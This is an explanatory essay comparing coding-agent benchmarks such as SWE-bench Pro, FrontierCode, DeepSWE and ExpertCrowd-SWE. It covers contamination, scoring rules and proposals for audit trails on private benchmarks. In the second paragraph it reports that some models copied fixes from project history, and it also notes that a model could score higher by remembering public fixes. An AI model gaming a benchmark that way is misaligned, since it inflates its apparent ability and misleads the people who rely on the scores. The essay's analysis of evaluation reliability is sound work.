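Newer benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order when their scores are far apart. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, GPT-5.5 58.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.2%. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the same models scored 13.4%, 6.3% and 4.7% on the hardest part of its FrontierCode benchmark. Opus 4.8's score was more than 50 points lower there, but the order was the same. Opus 4.8 also led GPT-5.5 on Senior SWE-Bench, by 24.0% to 16.0%.

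A different set of tasks reversed the order of that pair. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the project history, and replaced it with DeepSWE, a set of 113 newly written tasks. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73, The Decoder reports. Artificial Analysis soon replaced DeepSWE as well, and version 2.1 of the index uses a form of FrontierCode, according to the firm's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

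Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by 99.1% to 96.9% on Pro V2, but Astra led by 17 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Statistical noise is unlikely to explain a lead that large. V2's fixes are old and public, while ExpertCrowd-SWE's are new, so Fable 5.1 could have done better on V2 by remembering fixes. But the scaffolds and reasoning settings also differed, and V2's tasks may be too easy to show what Astra does better.

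DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE disagree even though both use newly written tasks. On DeepSWE, only 0.9 points separate Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the two leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models are spread over 35 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that their benchmark detects differences that others miss. That may be true, but selecting harder tasks or giving partial credit can also widen the spread, so a wide spread alone isn't evidence of accuracy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks third on one benchmark and sixth on the other, and the scores don't show which rank better predicts its usefulness.

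The scoring rule alone can change a ranking. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight submissions on GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that test how well agents make code run faster. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.45. Rescoring the same SWE-fficiency results with a rule like GSO's raised the correlation to 0.76. With only eight submissions these correlations are imprecise, but most of the apparent disagreement seems to have come from the difference in scoring rules.

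For someone choosing a model, a large lead on several dissimilar benchmarks is good evidence of greater ability, but a lead of a few points on one benchmark, old or new, is almost no evidence.

### Audit trails and private benchmarks

Private tasks protect against contamination, but they also prevent outsiders from finding faults. The contradictory flipt test was found because anyone could read it. Nobody outside Scale AI can check the 276 tasks in SWE-bench Pro's commercial set. If they have faults as often as the public tasks did, about 80 of them are faulty.

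AI companies now also quote results from benchmarks they built themselves. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reports scores on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" of 73.1% for the new model and 68.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The announcement does not describe the tasks or how OpenAI checked them, and it gives no Expert-SWE scores for other companies' models. The 4.6-point gain is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of tasks. It could easily be luck if there were 100 tasks, but would be more than twice its standard error if there were 1,000. Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor have also published scores on internal benchmarks.

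Ganhotra proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would also cover internal benchmarks. Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what precautions were taken against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Any cleaner part of the benchmark would get a second score.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and published the share of broken tasks but not a list of them, so nobody else could recalculate a model's score on the 70% of tasks that were sound. Scale AI had to repeat much of the audit before anyone could run models on a cleaned set.

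Disclosure can also stop a misleading score from reaching a leaderboard. In September 2026 a team asked Scale AI not to publish the team's own pending result of 570 out of Pro's 731 public tasks. That score, 78.0%, would have led the official board by more than 16 points. The team explained that it had written seven of the patches after failing the same tasks, and that 371 results contained traces of later public code or public tests.

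An audit trail has drawbacks. A detailed list of the tests' unstated requirements would help anyone trying to tune a system to them, and publishing the tasks of a private benchmark would defeat its purpose. An audit trail also depends on honest reporting unless someone independent can inspect the evidence.

Outsiders can run ExpertCrowd-SWE's 24 public tasks, read their graders and look for mistakes, but they couldn't find a fault in the 76 withheld tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge review a sample of runs and to publish how often the judge disagrees with their graders. If the sample includes withheld tasks, this would give readers some measure of the grading errors in tasks they can't see.
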